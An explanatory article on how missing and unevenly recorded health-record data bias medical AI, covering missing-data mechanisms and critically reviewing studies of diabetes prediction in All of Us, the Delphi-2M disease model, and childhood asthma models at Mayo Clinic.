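# Missing and unevenly recorded health data as a source of bias in medical AI

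## How gaps arise in health records

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file of a patient's visits, diagnoses, tests, drugs and notes. Clinics keep it for care and billing. Researchers and companies later reuse these records, often by the million, to train medical AI models, such as those that estimate how likely a patient is to have diabetes. They usually check the finished model on the same kind of records.

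A health record contains only what someone noticed, measured and wrote down. That depends partly on the patient's condition, but also on factors such as whether the patient could pay for a visit and what equipment the clinic had. A model may therefore work less well for patients with incomplete records, and testing it on the same records may not reveal the problem.

### From body to dataset

A raised blood sugar, for example, can fail to reach a research dataset at any of seven steps. The usual test, haemoglobin A1c, reflects the average sugar level over the past two or three months, and a result of 6.5% or more indicates diabetes. For a result to reach the dataset, the person has to seek care and get to a clinic, the clinic has to have the test, and a clinician has to order it. Then someone has to record the result, the record has to become digital, and whoever keeps it has to share it.

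Diabetes can go for years without symptoms, so many people with high blood sugar have no reason to see a doctor. Others suspect something is wrong but stay away because a visit costs a day's wages. In the United States, cost plays a large part in whether people reach a clinic. Among adults aged 18 to 64, 11.6% had no health insurance in 2025, according to *Health Insurance Coverage* (2026), a set of survey estimates from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). CDC's *U.S. Uninsured Rate Unchanged in 2025* (2026) puts the share at 21.9% for Hispanic adults, 11.3% for Black adults, 8.5% for White adults and 4.9% for Asian adults. It was 18.1% in states that had not expanded Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and 9.0% in states that had.

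A patient who reaches a clinic may still not be tested. The clinic may have no analyser, or no courier to a laboratory that has one. If the test is available, a clinician still has to decide that the patient needs it. Undertesting occurs when clinicians test one group less often than another at the same level of risk. Testing also depends on what patients report, since a doctor is more likely to order a diabetes test after hearing about thirst and weight loss. The presence or absence of a result therefore carries information about the patient or the care, apart from the result's value, which is known as informative missingness.

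A result can also be missing from the field where a researcher would look for it, for example because a nurse typed it into a free-text note instead. How much staff write down varies with the patient. *Are hospitals capturing Social Determinants of Health in patient health records?* (IJPDS, 2026) summarises a study of nine social facts in the records of 10,659 admissions to four hospitals in Calgary, Canada. Staff recorded marital status most often, while refugee status, immigrant status and ethnicity were among the facts they recorded least. Older patients, those with longer stays and those with more chronic conditions had fuller records of these facts. The most likely explanation is that more contact gives staff more occasions to write things down, which would apply to blood tests too.

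When clinics keep records on paper, someone has to type the values into a computer or scan the pages. Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts images of printed or handwritten text into machine-readable text; the term here includes AI models that read images directly. OCR can misread or skip a digit. It can also invent a value for a field that is blank on the paper form, which hides the gap.

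Health data that exist in digital form can still be missing from a research dataset, because patients use several clinics and a research programme may receive files from only some of them. Yang, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program*, compared the records in All of Us, a large US research cohort, with insurance claims. They estimated that adding the claims would bring in 90 more diagnosis codes, 99 more procedure codes and 53 more drug codes per person.

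Researchers' inclusion rules also remove people. Powers, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Caring for Communities*, studied patients of UNC Health, a state-owned hospital system in North Carolina, and counted only those with at least two encounters, 30 or more days apart, within five years. This is a sensible way to define an active patient, but it excludes anyone who had only one visit in that period.

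Small losses at each of the seven steps compound, so they can produce a large gap between patients even when no single step looks scandalous. Suppose, for illustration, that a fact about a well-off patient has a 95% chance of getting through each step and a fact about a poorer patient has a 90% chance, independently at each step. Then about 70% of the facts about the first patient get through all seven, compared with 48% of those about the second.

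### Four kinds of gap

What the dataset finally lacks depends on where the loss occurred.

Some people are missing from a study's data entirely because they have no health record, or none that meets the study's inclusion criteria. Someone who never sees a doctor leaves no blank field to count, so researchers can't detect this gap from the data alone.

A missing value is an empty field in the record of a patient who is in the dataset. For example, a patient who came in for a sprained ankle may have no blood-sugar reading.

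A label is the outcome a model learns to predict, such as "has diabetes", as read from the health record. Winkelman, Bergmann and colleagues, in *Population Estimates and Hypertension and Diabetes Prevalence* (2026), used a typical rule in Minnesota, counting a patient as having diabetes if the record held at least one diagnosis code from the last five years or one haemoglobin A1c result of 6.5 or more from the last three. Under such a rule, a patient with raised blood sugar but no diagnosis code or test is counted as not having diabetes, so the missing label cannot be told apart from a true negative.

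Missing group membership means that a patient's file does not show which group they belong to, for instance by ethnicity, so nobody can check how well a model works for that group. In the UNC Health data, race was missing for 304,308 of 2.1 million patients (14.4%) and ethnicity for 137,771 (6.5%). Some race entries were lost after the clinics recorded them, when the data was converted to a standard research format before reaching Powers and colleagues. The conversion kept only five race categories. It left race blank for patients recorded under any other category, and kept only the first race listed for patients with several.

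One event can create several gaps at once. For the patient with the sprained ankle, the absent test is a missing value if the model uses blood sugar as an input, and a missing label if the model predicts diabetes.

### Who is absent from the records

Finding people who are missing from health records requires a list of the population that does not come from clinics. The US Census Bureau has one, and with the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill it has been linking individuals' health records to its restricted census files. According to the bureau's project page, *Partnership*, the project aims to measure how representative the records are, correct studies for the resulting bias, and add social information that clinical databases lack.

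The Census Bureau publicised findings in December 2026 on who is missing from electronic health records. According to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Research Finds Electronic Health Records Miss Key Parts* (2026), the records leave out people who did not seek care (more of them men than women), people who could not get it, such as the uninsured, and people who did not need it. Leaving out healthy people makes a population look sicker than it is, while leaving out the uninsured hides some of its untreated disease. These two errors could cancel out in an overall average and still leave the figures for particular groups badly wrong.

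Winkelman and colleagues measured the gaps in Minnesota by pooling records from the state's 11 largest health systems, removing duplicates, and comparing the people seen between 2018 and 2020 with the 2020 census. The records included 5.27 million people, equal to 92.4% of the census count. The ratio of patients to residents was 0.97 for women and girls and 0.88 for men and boys. The difference was wider between the ages of 18 and 44, at 1.04 for women and 0.85 for men. By race and ethnicity, the ratio ranged from 0.68 for American Indian and Alaska Native people to 1.17 for Black people, with 0.74 for Hispanic people and 0.90 for White people.

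A ratio above 1, such as the 1.17 for Black Minnesotans, can arise because people move in and out over three years, the census misses some residents, and a clinic and a census form may assign the same person to different groups. Mismatched group labels can also lower a group's ratio. The records held about 80,000 more people under "other" (a category that included unknown and missing race) than the census did, while the total shortfall of American Indian and Alaska Native patients was about 18,000. Some of those 18,000 may well have been in the records under the wrong heading, and others may have used clinics outside the 11 systems. Totals alone can't always distinguish people who are missing from the records from people whose group was recorded wrongly or not at all.

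Linking individuals avoids this problem because it shows whether each person in the census sample has a health record and how the clinic described them. In *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026) linked 5.86 million primary care patients to census data to study both missing and conflicting race and ethnicity entries.

Health records sometimes over-represent people from the poorest neighbourhoods. Powers and colleagues ranked North Carolina's neighbourhoods by a deprivation index and found that UNC Health's patients were over-represented at both ends, with 56.1% living in the least or most deprived quarter, compared with 47.6% of the state's residents. They suggest that clinic locations and the system's financial assistance programme may explain this. In nearly half of the state's neighbourhoods, however, patients made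 up less than 5% of residents. *Using Electronic Health Records to Understand the Population of Local Children* reports that records in the city of Durham captured a larger share of children in poorer neighbourhoods but a smaller share in neighbourhoods with more Black residents, with the widest racial gap in the poorest ones. Treating people who cannot pay can bring them into a hospital's data, but their records may not be as complete as other people's.

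Health records can also include people who have left the area. In England, residents register with a general practitioner (GP), and the registration can remain after they move away. *Correcting for the Inflated Adult Population Denominator* describes how these inactive records look like those of people who never have a health event. In north-east London, Wilk found that health records overcounted men by 7.9% and women by 2.7% compared with the census. Counting only people with a recent GP encounter did not improve the match, as it gave a total 11.6% below the census. An inactive record may belong to someone who is healthy, has moved away, or cannot get an appointment.

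One remedy for missing people is weighting, in which an analyst counts each patient from an under-represented group as more than one. *Deploying the REACHnet Multi-State EHR-Based Network for Disease Surveillance (MENDS) node* (2026) describes a US surveillance network that weights its patients to match national population figures. Weighting by race or ethnicity requires a reliable count of each group, which may become harder to obtain. KFF's *Proposed Changes to Demographic Data Collection in the Census* (2026) discusses a proposed federal rule, from September 2026, that would prohibit the census from collecting race and ethnicity. Weighting also assumes that the patients a clinic saw resemble the people in the same group whom it did not see.

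### Missing at random and not at random

Let Y be a person's true blood sugar, whether or not anyone measured it, and let X be everything else in the file, such as age and insurance. Let R be 1 if the file contains the blood-sugar result and 0 if not. The three standard definitions of missing data differ in what the chance that R = 1 depends on.

Missing completely at random: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1). The chance is the same for everyone.

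Blood sugar values are missing at random when P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). The chance that a person's blood sugar is recorded may differ between people with different recorded characteristics (X), but among people who share those characteristics it does not depend on the blood sugar itself (Y).

Data are missing not at random when the probability that a value is recorded, P(R = 1 | X, Y), still depends on the value itself (Y) after accounting for the other information in the record (X). For example, among people whose records otherwise look alike, those with raised blood sugar might be more likely, or less likely, to have a blood sugar result.

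Data that are "missing at random" in the statistical sense can still have a strong social pattern. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 500 have insurance and 500 do not. Fifty of the insured and 100 of the uninsured have raised blood sugar, so the true share across the town is 15%.

Suppose first that everyone takes the test and the laboratory loses four in ten samples, regardless of whose they are. About 600 results remain, and about 90 of them are raised, which is still 15%. The data are missing completely at random, so the town's estimate is less precise but not biased.

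Now suppose that no tubes break, but only 80% of the insured and 40% of the uninsured get a test, and that within each group, who gets tested doesn't depend on blood sugar. The clinic has 400 results from insured people and 200 from uninsured people, with 40 raised in each group. The raw share is 80 in 600, or 13.3%, which is below the true 15%. These data are missing at random. Because the file shows who has insurance, an analyst can recover the 15% by applying each group's rate (10% and 20%) to all 500 of its members.

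The correction fails if the clinic never recorded who was insured. Of the 150 people with raised blood sugar, 80 (53%) had a test, compared with 520 (61%) of the other 850. Without insurance status in the records, the chance of having a result depends on blood sugar, so the same missing results now count as missing not at random. A gap in social information can therefore turn a correctable gap in blood tests into one that nobody can correct.

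Data can also be missing not at random even when the file records whether each person is insured. The clinic has results for 200 of the 500 uninsured people, and 40 of those results are raised. The other 300 people have no result. At least three different explanations would fit these records exactly.

| What happened among the uninsured | Tested, if sugar is raised | Tested, if it is not | Raised among the 300 untested | True share with raised sugar |
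|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar made no difference (missing at random) | 40% | 40% | 60 | 20% |
| People with raised sugar stayed away more (not at random) | 25% | 47% | 120 | 32% |
| Symptoms brought people in (not at random) | 80% | 36% | 10 | 10% |

The clinic's data can't show which of these rows is correct, because that would require comparing the blood sugar of tested and untested people, and the untested people's blood sugar is missing. A larger dataset wouldn't help, since ten times as many patients would give the same proportions. On their own, the 200 results show only that the true share of people with raised blood sugar lies between 8% (if none of the untested have it) and 68% (if all of them do).

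Settling this requires outside information. A clinic could test a random sample of the people with blanks, or an analyst could link the files to another source. Otherwise, the analyst has to assume that one of the rows applies and defend the choice. Better access to care addresses the problem earlier. *The Lifecycle of Electronic Health Record Data in HIV-Related Big Data Studies* (2025), an interview study set in the US Deep South, lists the available statistical corrections but concludes that making care affordable and available may be the best way to reduce under-representation there.

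### What a model does with a blank

Many kinds of model need a number in every field, so developers have to deal with missing values. Imputation fills each one with an estimate. The simplest method uses the average of the recorded values, and better ones estimate from patients who are similar in other respects. In the town above, imputing the 300 missing results from the 200 uninsured people with results would give about 60 raised values. This estimate is right if the data are missing at random, but if people with raised blood sugar stayed away from testing, it misses half of the cases among untested people.

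A missing-value indicator is a model input that shows whether the record contained a value. Developers can use it alongside imputation or, in some models, in place of imputation. It allows a model to use informative missingness. For example, if doctors order a test mainly for patients who worry them, the existence of a result predicts illness regardless of its value. But the model has then learned one clinic's testing habits. If another clinic skips the test because it has run out of supplies, a missing result there reflects the shortage rather than the doctor's level of concern.

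Sensitivity and balanced accuracy are two common measures of performance in this field. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the model flags. If 100 people in 1,000 have diabetes and the model flags 70 of them, its sensitivity is 70%. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and the share of people without the condition whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. If the model leaves 810 of the 900 people without diabetes unflagged, that share is 90% and the balanced accuracy is 80%. Averaging the two shares prevents a model from scoring well just because most people don't have the condition. A model that never flags anyone would be right about 900 people in 1,000, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%.

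Many models produce a risk score, and someone must choose the threshold above which the model flags a patient. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

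An audit here is mainly a check of how well a model performs for different patient groups. The auditor computes performance measures separately for, say, insured and uninsured patients and compares them, treating the labels as correct. If raised blood sugar went untested in one group, some of that group's labels are wrong, and the auditor counts it as correct when the model overlooks those patients as it has learned to do. The comparison also leaves out people who never reached a clinic.

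## Care delayed by cost, and diabetes prediction in the All of Us cohort

Auditing a model by access to care requires knowing which patients had trouble getting care, and clinics rarely record this. Earlier studies mostly used race or insurance as a stand-in. All of Us, the US research cohort, has participants' own answers about access to care, along with many of their health records. In *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, Zink, Luan and Chen (2024) used both sources to study how access problems affect the records and, in turn, a model that predicts type 2 diabetes. Nature Health published the study in 2026 as *Access to care affects electronic health record reliability and AI-driven disease prediction*. The figures here come from the December 2024 preprint.

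### Who had trouble getting care

The study covers 134,513 participants who had answered the cohort's survey on healthcare access and whose health records All of Us had received. Participants answered questions about the previous 12 months. Some questions were about cost, such as whether they had taken a cheaper prescription drug to save money. Others were about whether they had put off care and why, with possible reasons including transport, childcare and time off work.

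Zink and colleagues classed people who reported an affordability problem as having "cost-constrained care", those who reported putting off care as having "delayed care", and those who reported neither as having "standard care". There were 57,654 people with cost-constrained care and 46,582 with delayed care, including about 32,000 who were in both groups. In total, 53.6% of the sample had at least one of the problems. This definition of low access is broad. It treats someone who once chose a cheaper drug the same as someone who went a year without seeing a doctor, which probably dilutes any effect of a severe lack of care.

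Half of White participants had standard care, compared with 39.4% of Black and 32.5% of Hispanic participants. People with low access were also younger (the delayed-care group averaged 47.3 years, compared with 59.4 for the standard-care group), yet they reported more illness. After adjustment for age, 7.7% of people with standard care said they had type 2 diabetes, compared with 11.4% with delayed care and 12.5% with cost-constrained care. The pattern held for all of the 15 most common conditions except breast cancer.

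### Diagnoses that patients reported and records lacked

Another All of Us survey asks participants which conditions they have had. For each of 37 conditions, Zink and colleagues counted how many of the people who reported it had no matching diagnosis anywhere in their health record. They treated the patient's report as correct and the missing diagnosis as an error in the record.

For 29 of the 37 conditions (78%), the diagnosis was missing from the record significantly more often among people with low access. The differences were modest, but in a sample this large even small differences reach statistical significance. Among people who reported high blood pressure, the diagnosis was missing for 47% of those with low access and 41% of those with standard care. For depression, the figures were 64% and 60%. A regression that adjusted for the type of condition estimated the effect of low access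 at about 1 percentage point, or 2 points when only the past year of the record counted, which is about as much history as many prediction models use.

People with low access lacked an average of 2.0 diagnoses, compared with 1.7 for the others. Part of that difference must exist because the low-access group reported more conditions.

Rates of missing diagnoses were high in both groups. Four in ten people with standard care and high blood pressure had no record of the condition, so poor access to care cannot be the only cause. The survey covers any condition a person has ever had, so it may include a bout of depression from 1995 that predates the digital record. The study also counted acid reflux as recorded only if one particular code appeared, so the diagnosis would appear to be missing if a clinician had chosen a code with nearly the same meaning.

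The largest cause may be care at other clinics, since All of Us usually receives records only from the organisation through which a person enrolled. Yang and colleagues compared All of Us records with insurance claims for 246,128 participants. They found that 59.4% of the diagnoses, procedures and drugs in the two sources fell in months when only one source had any record for that person. Participants with lower incomes or less education, Hispanic participants and those on Medicaid had relatively more of their care recorded in the claims, so their All of Us records were probably less complete.

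This offers another explanation for the 78%. A poorer patient's diagnosis may be missing because no doctor made it, or because the clinic that made it doesn't send data to All of Us. The patients in this comparison reported the condition themselves, so most had presumably heard of it from a clinician somewhere, which favours the second explanation. The effect on a prediction model is the same either way, but the remedies differ. Linking insurance claims would recover care given elsewhere, except for uninsured people, who generate few claims, but it would not help patients who never received care.

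### Predicting new diabetes

Zink and colleagues set up the prediction task for a health system that has only its own records. They included 52,046 participants whose records showed no type 2 diabetes on the day of their health survey. The inputs came from the previous two years of the record: diagnoses, the number of procedures and drugs, age, gender, race and ethnicity, and yes-or-no flags for abnormal measurements, such as a body mass index above 30 or a glucose reading above 126. The label was whether type 2 diabetes appeared in the record in the following two years, which happened for about 0.6% of participants.

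The better of the two models they tried was a LASSO, a form of logistic regression that drops inputs that add little. Its AUC was 0.754. They chose the threshold that maximised Youden's J, which amounts to maximising balanced accuracy.

In the preprint, sensitivity differed significantly between the access groups, but AUC did not. The model flagged 66.4% of new cases among people with standard care and 57.0% among those with delayed care, a gap of 9.4 percentage points. The gap in balanced accuracy was smaller, at 3.6 points, because the model also correctly left a slightly larger share of people without diabetes unflagged in the low-access groups.

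The case counts in the table are estimates from the rounded incidence rates, and the last column gives the usual 95% interval for a percentage based on that many cases.

| Access group | Participants | Mean age | New cases (approx.) | Sensitivity | Interval in the preprint | Interval from the number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | 23,705 | 58.3 | 140 | 66.4% | 65.9–67.0% | 59–74% |
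| Cost-constrained care | 22,822 | 49.9 | 160 | 58.2% | 57.6–58.9% | 51–66% |
| Delayed care | 18,626 | 45.4 | 130 | 57.0% | 56.3–57.7% | 48–66% |

The preprint's confidence intervals for sensitivity look far too narrow. Sensitivity depends only on the 130 to 160 people in each group who developed diabetes, but the published widths match what the standard formula gives for every participant in the group, with or without diabetes. Calculated from the cases alone, the intervals overlap, and the 9.4-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 or 12 points. The gap may well be real, but there are too few cases to rule out chance. The AUC results fit this more cautious reading, and their overall interval does have about the width one would expect from 300 cases.

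Age could also produce a gap of this kind without any fault in the records. Diabetes becomes more common with age, so a model that uses age will give younger people lower scores, and the people with delayed care were on average 13 years younger than those with standard care. If the same threshold was used for all the groups, as seems to have been the case, a larger share of the delayed-care group would fall below it, both among people with diabetes and among those without. The expected result would be lower sensitivity, slightly fewer false alarms and a similar AUC. Comparing people of the same age would help separate the two explanations, but the preprint reports no such comparison.

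### Damage to the inputs and to the label

In this study, poor access to care could make both the inputs and the label less accurate. A person who skips appointments has fewer diagnoses and measurements on record, and the preprint describes no missing-value indicator for its measurement flags. If the glucose flag stayed at "no" when there was no test, an untested person had the same flag as a person with normal glucose.

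The label is wrong if a person's new diabetes goes untested during the two years. It is also wrong if an old case is counted as new. Zink and colleagues excluded people whose record already showed type 2 diabetes, but apparently not people who had only reported having it. Someone diagnosed years earlier at another clinic could therefore enter the study as free of the disease, then count as a new case when a local doctor recorded the diagnosis.

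To separate these effects properly, researchers would need to give everyone a blood test at the start and end of the two years. Zink and colleagues had no such data, and they list the unchecked labels among the study's limitations. They could still change the inputs, keep the labels the same and see whether the gap closed.

They first added an input for whether each person had standard care. This would help if people with poor access to care had a higher risk of diabetes that the other inputs did not capture. The AUC did not change, and sensitivity and balanced accuracy rose slightly for the delayed-care group, so flagging that a record may be incomplete evidently does little to make up for the missing data.

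The second change added the conditions that participants had reported in the survey. Sensitivity in the cost-constrained group rose from 58.2% to 69.4%. Sensitivity and balanced accuracy also rose significantly for people with delayed care, and the gaps with the standard-care group shrank greatly or disappeared. The increase in AUC was not statistically significant. Zink and colleagues conclude that missing and noisy data caused part of the original gap.

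The reasoning is sound because the labels were the same before and after, so an improvement has to come from better inputs. But it doesn't establish how much harm the labels do, since both versions of the test count a person with undiagnosed diabetes as healthy.

### How far self-report can be trusted

An extra 11.2 points among roughly 160 cases is about 18 people. It is unclear whether a clinic could have caught their diabetes early, because the model may have used their own reports of having it. The preprint says that the model received all self-reported conditions, and the survey's list included type 2 diabetes, but the preprint does not say whether the researchers left that item out.

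If they kept the diabetes answer in the model, some of the gain may have come from patients who already knew they had diabetes but whose records didn't show it yet. People with low access have less complete records, so they would account for more of these cases, and the remedy would appear to help them most, as it did. Finding such patients is useful to a clinic, which can then treat them, but it isn't early detection. With only about 300 new cases in the whole study, a few dozen such patients would change the result. Rerunning the model without the diabetes answer, and without the participants who gave it, would show how much of the gain remains.

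Patients also make mistakes about their own conditions. Crull, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Concordance Between Survey and Electronic Health Record Data*, linked survey answers to the health records of 34,908 people in seven US health systems. Diabetes had the best agreement of the 12 medical conditions they compared, with a kappa of 0.71 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The diabetes rates were almost equal, at 9.6% in the records and 9.4% in the answers, but about a quarter of those with diabetes in their record did not report it, and about a quarter of those who reported it had no record of it. For anaemia the kappa was only 0.26, and about two-thirds of the people with anaemia in each source did not have it in the other.

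Crull and colleagues treated the record as the standard for medical conditions, while Zink's team did the opposite. Both choices are defensible because neither source is always right. A patient may not recognise the term "aortic aneurysm" or may prefer not to mention a drug problem, and in All of Us these two conditions appeared more often in records than in survey answers. *Comparing medical history data derived from electronic health records and survey answers* (2022), another study of the cohort, found the best agreement for cancers, with a positive agreement score of only 0.45 out of 1.

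Survey answers with errors like these can still help a model if they contain some information that the record lacks, and the rise in sensitivity suggests that they did. But the errors weaken the claim that records are less reliable for people with low access to care, since part of the 78% could reflect differences in how the groups answer surveys.

Comparing surveys with records has a more serious limit, because people can't report a diagnosis they never received. In *Health Insurance Is Associated with Decreased Odds for Undiagnosed Prediabetes* (2020), 6.8% of a sample of 13,029 American adults had undiagnosed type 2 diabetes and 45.8% had undiagnosed prediabetes. The two together affected 57.6% of uninsured people, compared with 51.2% of those with private insurance and 47.2% of those on Medicaid. These people would truthfully say that they knew of no diabetes, and their records would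 agree, so the records would appear complete. The comparison therefore misses undiagnosed cases, which matter most for early detection and are more common among the uninsured.

The participants are also volunteers, and those who answer several surveys are an even more selective group. *Epidemiology of atrial fibrillation in the All of Us Research Program* (2022) used an early snapshot of the cohort, in which only 12% of 173,099 eligible participants had both a medical history survey and a health record. That 12% were somewhat more likely to be female and White than the rest. *Healthcare experiences and the cycle of genomic healthcare disparities* (2026) found that people who answered the access survey were more often White, better educated and better off than the cohort as a whole, and that over 90% of them felt respected by healthcare providers. People who avoid clinics altogether are unlikely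 to be in the sample, so the diabetes prediction study probably describes milder cases of poor access, in which people still have a health record that a survey can supplement.

Letting patients send in their own records has the same problem. All of Us participants can connect the online portals of several clinics, which should help capture care given elsewhere. Zeng, Waxse and Denny (2026), in *Robust replication of associations across patient-mediated and provider-sourced EHR data*, found that 75.8% of the 19,703 people whose records came this way were White and 16.1% had household incomes under $25,000. Among the 373,887 people whose records came from providers, 52.2% were White and 24.5% had household incomes under $25,000.

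A short questionnaire in the waiting room would be easier to offer to everyone. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that clinics seldom have such data in a usable form, and suggest that future work look for signs of poor access in notes and visit histories instead, which would avoid collecting new data. But in their first experiment, the model barely improved when it was given data on who had poor access, so there is little reason to expect much from this approach.

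### Delphi-2M and the source of a diagnosis

In the All of Us study, survey answers and health records were separate, so the researchers could compare them. Other datasets merge such sources before training, and a model can then learn from which sources were available for each person. This happened with Delphi-2M. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a British volunteer cohort, and described it in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*.

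Delphi-2M adapts the design of GPT-2, an early language model, to process diagnoses instead of words. Its input is a person's diagnoses in order, each with the age at which it first appeared, along with the person's sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. It estimates the rate at which that person will develop each of more than 1,000 diseases, or die. It can generate a whole future course of illness by drawing the next event from these rates, adding it to the history and repeating.

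UK Biobank compiled diagnoses from participants' own reports, general practice, hospital admissions, and cancer and death registries, but not every source was available for every person and period. When a source is absent, all the diagnoses it would have supplied are missing together, and Shmatko and colleagues found that the model had learned this pattern. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicted rates about ten times higher, on average, in people whose history included some other hospital record. Hospitals supplied 93% of septicaemia diagnoses, and the model's predicted rate of septicaemia was eight times as high in people with any other hospital data as in people without it.

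Some of that difference is genuine, since people who have been in hospital are sicker than those who have not. Shmatko and colleagues allow for this but conclude that some of the associations are artefacts of incomplete data. The model would predict a lower risk for a person whose hospital file never reached UK Biobank than for an equally ill person whose file did.

They also tested the model, unchanged, on 1.93 million people in Denmark, where a national register covers hospital admissions for the whole population. The average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank, so most of the model's ability to rank people does not seem to depend on the British pattern of missing sources. However, a model can rank people well and still give some of them rates several times too high or too low.

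Delphi-2M predicted diabetes less well than a single haemoglobin A1c result. Its inputs include no blood tests, and the measurements listed for the All of Us model include glucose but not haemoglobin A1c. A long medical history, even one supplemented with patients' own reports, is a weaker guide to diabetes than haemoglobin A1c, a test that people with poor access to care are less likely to have had.

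## Poorer households and incomplete records in childhood asthma

Few clinics have survey answers like those in All of Us, or a record of income, so a hospital often can't check whether a model works worse for its poorer patients. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, used the home address instead, which almost every record contains. In 2022, Juhn and colleagues applied this method to two models that predict asthma attacks in children.

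*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* (Razzano, 2026) reviews 17 studies. It reports that in one of them, the balanced error was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter of children as for the rest, and 41% of poorer children had missing records, compared with 24% of the others. The original study contains these figures, but they cover less than the review suggests. The ratio is based on 15 poor children, and the percentages refer to a single field, asthma severity.

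### Ranking families by their homes

The HOUSES index (from "housing-based socioeconomic status") uses four features of a home: the number of bedrooms, the number of bathrooms, the floor area and the estimated value. County assessors collect these for property tax, and the data are public. *Beyond biological risk*, a study of kidney transplants in children that used the index, describes the calculation. Each feature becomes a z-score, which is its distance from the county average in standard deviations, and the four are added up:

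HOUSES = z(bedrooms) + z(bathrooms) + z(floor area) + z(value)

A home scores 0 if it is average on all four measures and −4 if it is one standard deviation below average on each. Researchers split the scores into quarters and usually treat the lowest quarter as poor.

The index can be calculated without asking patients any questions, and an old address is enough to calculate a score for an earlier date. According to *Decentralized subject recruitment for a prospective community surveillance system*, it is available in all 50 US states. But the tax data do not show how many people live in a home, so three families sharing a large house would look well off. And because the scores are relative to the county, a home that scores as poor in a rich county may be better than an average one elsewhere.

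### A result from 15 children

The asthma models came from a decision-support tool that summarised each child's record for clinicians every three months and estimated the child's risk of an exacerbation in the next year. An exacerbation was defined as an attack that led to an emergency visit, a hospital stay, or an unscheduled visit with a prescription for oral steroids. Seol, Shrestha and colleagues (2021) tested the tool in a randomised trial of 184 children, reported in *Artificial intelligence-assisted clinical decision support for childhood asthma management*. Exacerbations occurred in 12% of children whose clinicians had the tool and 15% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians estimated that reviewing a child's record took 3.5 minutes with the tool and 11.3 without it. Only 22 children in the trial were known to live in homes in the poorest quarter,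 too few to show whether the tool worked less well for them.

Juhn and colleagues studied bias using records of children with persistent asthma from one Mayo practice in Olmsted County, Minnesota. They trained two models on 133 children and tested them on 113. One was naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from each input as if the inputs were independent. The other was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

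They compared groups by balanced error rate (1 minus balanced accuracy), which is the average of the share of exacerbations the model missed and the share of children without exacerbations it wrongly flagged.

The test set had 15 children from the poorest quarter of homes, of whom eight had an exacerbation. The published percentages imply that naive Bayes missed five of the eight and wrongly flagged three of the other seven, for a balanced error of 53%. Among the 92 children from better-off homes, it missed 12 of 29 exacerbations and wrongly flagged 23 of the other 63, for a balanced error of 39%. The ratio of the poorer group's balanced error to the better-off group's was 1.35 for naive Bayes and 1.25 for the boosting model.

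If naive Bayes had caught one more of the eight exacerbations, the ratio would have dropped to 1.19, below the 1.25 that Juhn and colleagues used as a rule of thumb for a meaningful difference. With two more, it would have been 1.03. The study gives no confidence intervals, but the gap is roughly 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 27 points by a rough calculation. Splitting the same children in other ways gave ratios as large or larger, such as 1.75 for boys compared with girls in naive Bayes. Juhn and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and the error gap by household wealth is best treated as a reason to repeat the comparison in a larger group.

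### The missing fields

The evidence that poorer children had less complete records is stronger. Juhn and colleagues checked seven items relevant to asthma care over the previous three years. In the training set, 41% of poorer children (9 of 22) had no recorded asthma severity, compared with 24% of the other children (24 of 102). The difference was wider in the test set, at 53% and 25%. The table combines both sets.

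| Item missing from the record | Poorest quarter (37 children) | Others (194 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking status | 65% | 38% |
| Missed school | 62% | 39% |
| Adherence to asthma care | 62% | 45% |
| Recommendation under national asthma guidelines | 57% | 41% |
| Asthma severity | 46% | 24% |
| Asthma type | 97% | 90% |
| Routine check-up | 14% | 12% |

All seven differences are in the same direction, and those for smoking, missed school and severity are too large to explain easily by chance. The similar figures for check-ups suggest that poorer children did come to the clinic, but that the clinic recorded less about them.

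Unequal access to the online patient portal, through which parents can report symptoms, may be part of the explanation. In unpublished data that Juhn and colleagues cite, 68% of families in the poorest quarter had portal access, compared with 92% in the richest. At the end of a clinical trial, scores from a standard asthma questionnaire were available for 99% of children with portal access and 77% of those without.

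They also looked for children who met the criteria for asthma but had no diagnosis. The shares in the training set were 12% for the poorest quarter and 9.8% for the others. This is hardly a difference, since the poorer group had only four such children.

### Did the gaps cause the errors?

Juhn and colleagues describe incomplete records as a possible mechanism for the models' worse performance, but their study did not test this. Later statements are firmer. In an article from Mayo Clinic, Juhn presents missing and inaccurate data as the source of the bias, and Razzano states that data gaps drive it.

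Naive Bayes, the model with the larger gap, used only five inputs: previous exacerbations, symptoms, hospital visits for asthma, and two types of medication. None of the seven items in the table is among them, so a blank for asthma severity, for example, could not have directly affected its predictions. The blanks may still be a sign of thin records that also omit symptoms or earlier attacks, but unrecorded attacks cannot be counted from the records.

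Other explanations fit the same data. The training data included only 22 poor children, six of whom had an exacerbation. Mould or traffic fumes in poor housing may trigger attacks, and the five inputs do not capture either. The gap may also be due to chance.

Two experiments would help show whether missing data explains the models' higher error rates for poorer children. In the first, researchers could fill the gaps in the records by asking parents or searching the full charts, then rerun the models with the same outcomes and see whether the difference in error rates disappears. Zink and colleagues did something similar for people who had delayed care, by adding self-reported conditions. In the second, researchers could delete items from better-off children's records in the pattern found among poorer children. If the errors then rose to the level seen in poorer children, missing data would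 be enough to explain the difference. Both experiments would require asking every family about attacks, because a child whose parents managed an attack at home otherwise counts as having had none. Measuring the difference in error rates to within 10 percentage points would require a test set with roughly 100 children with an exacerbation and 100 without in each wealth group.

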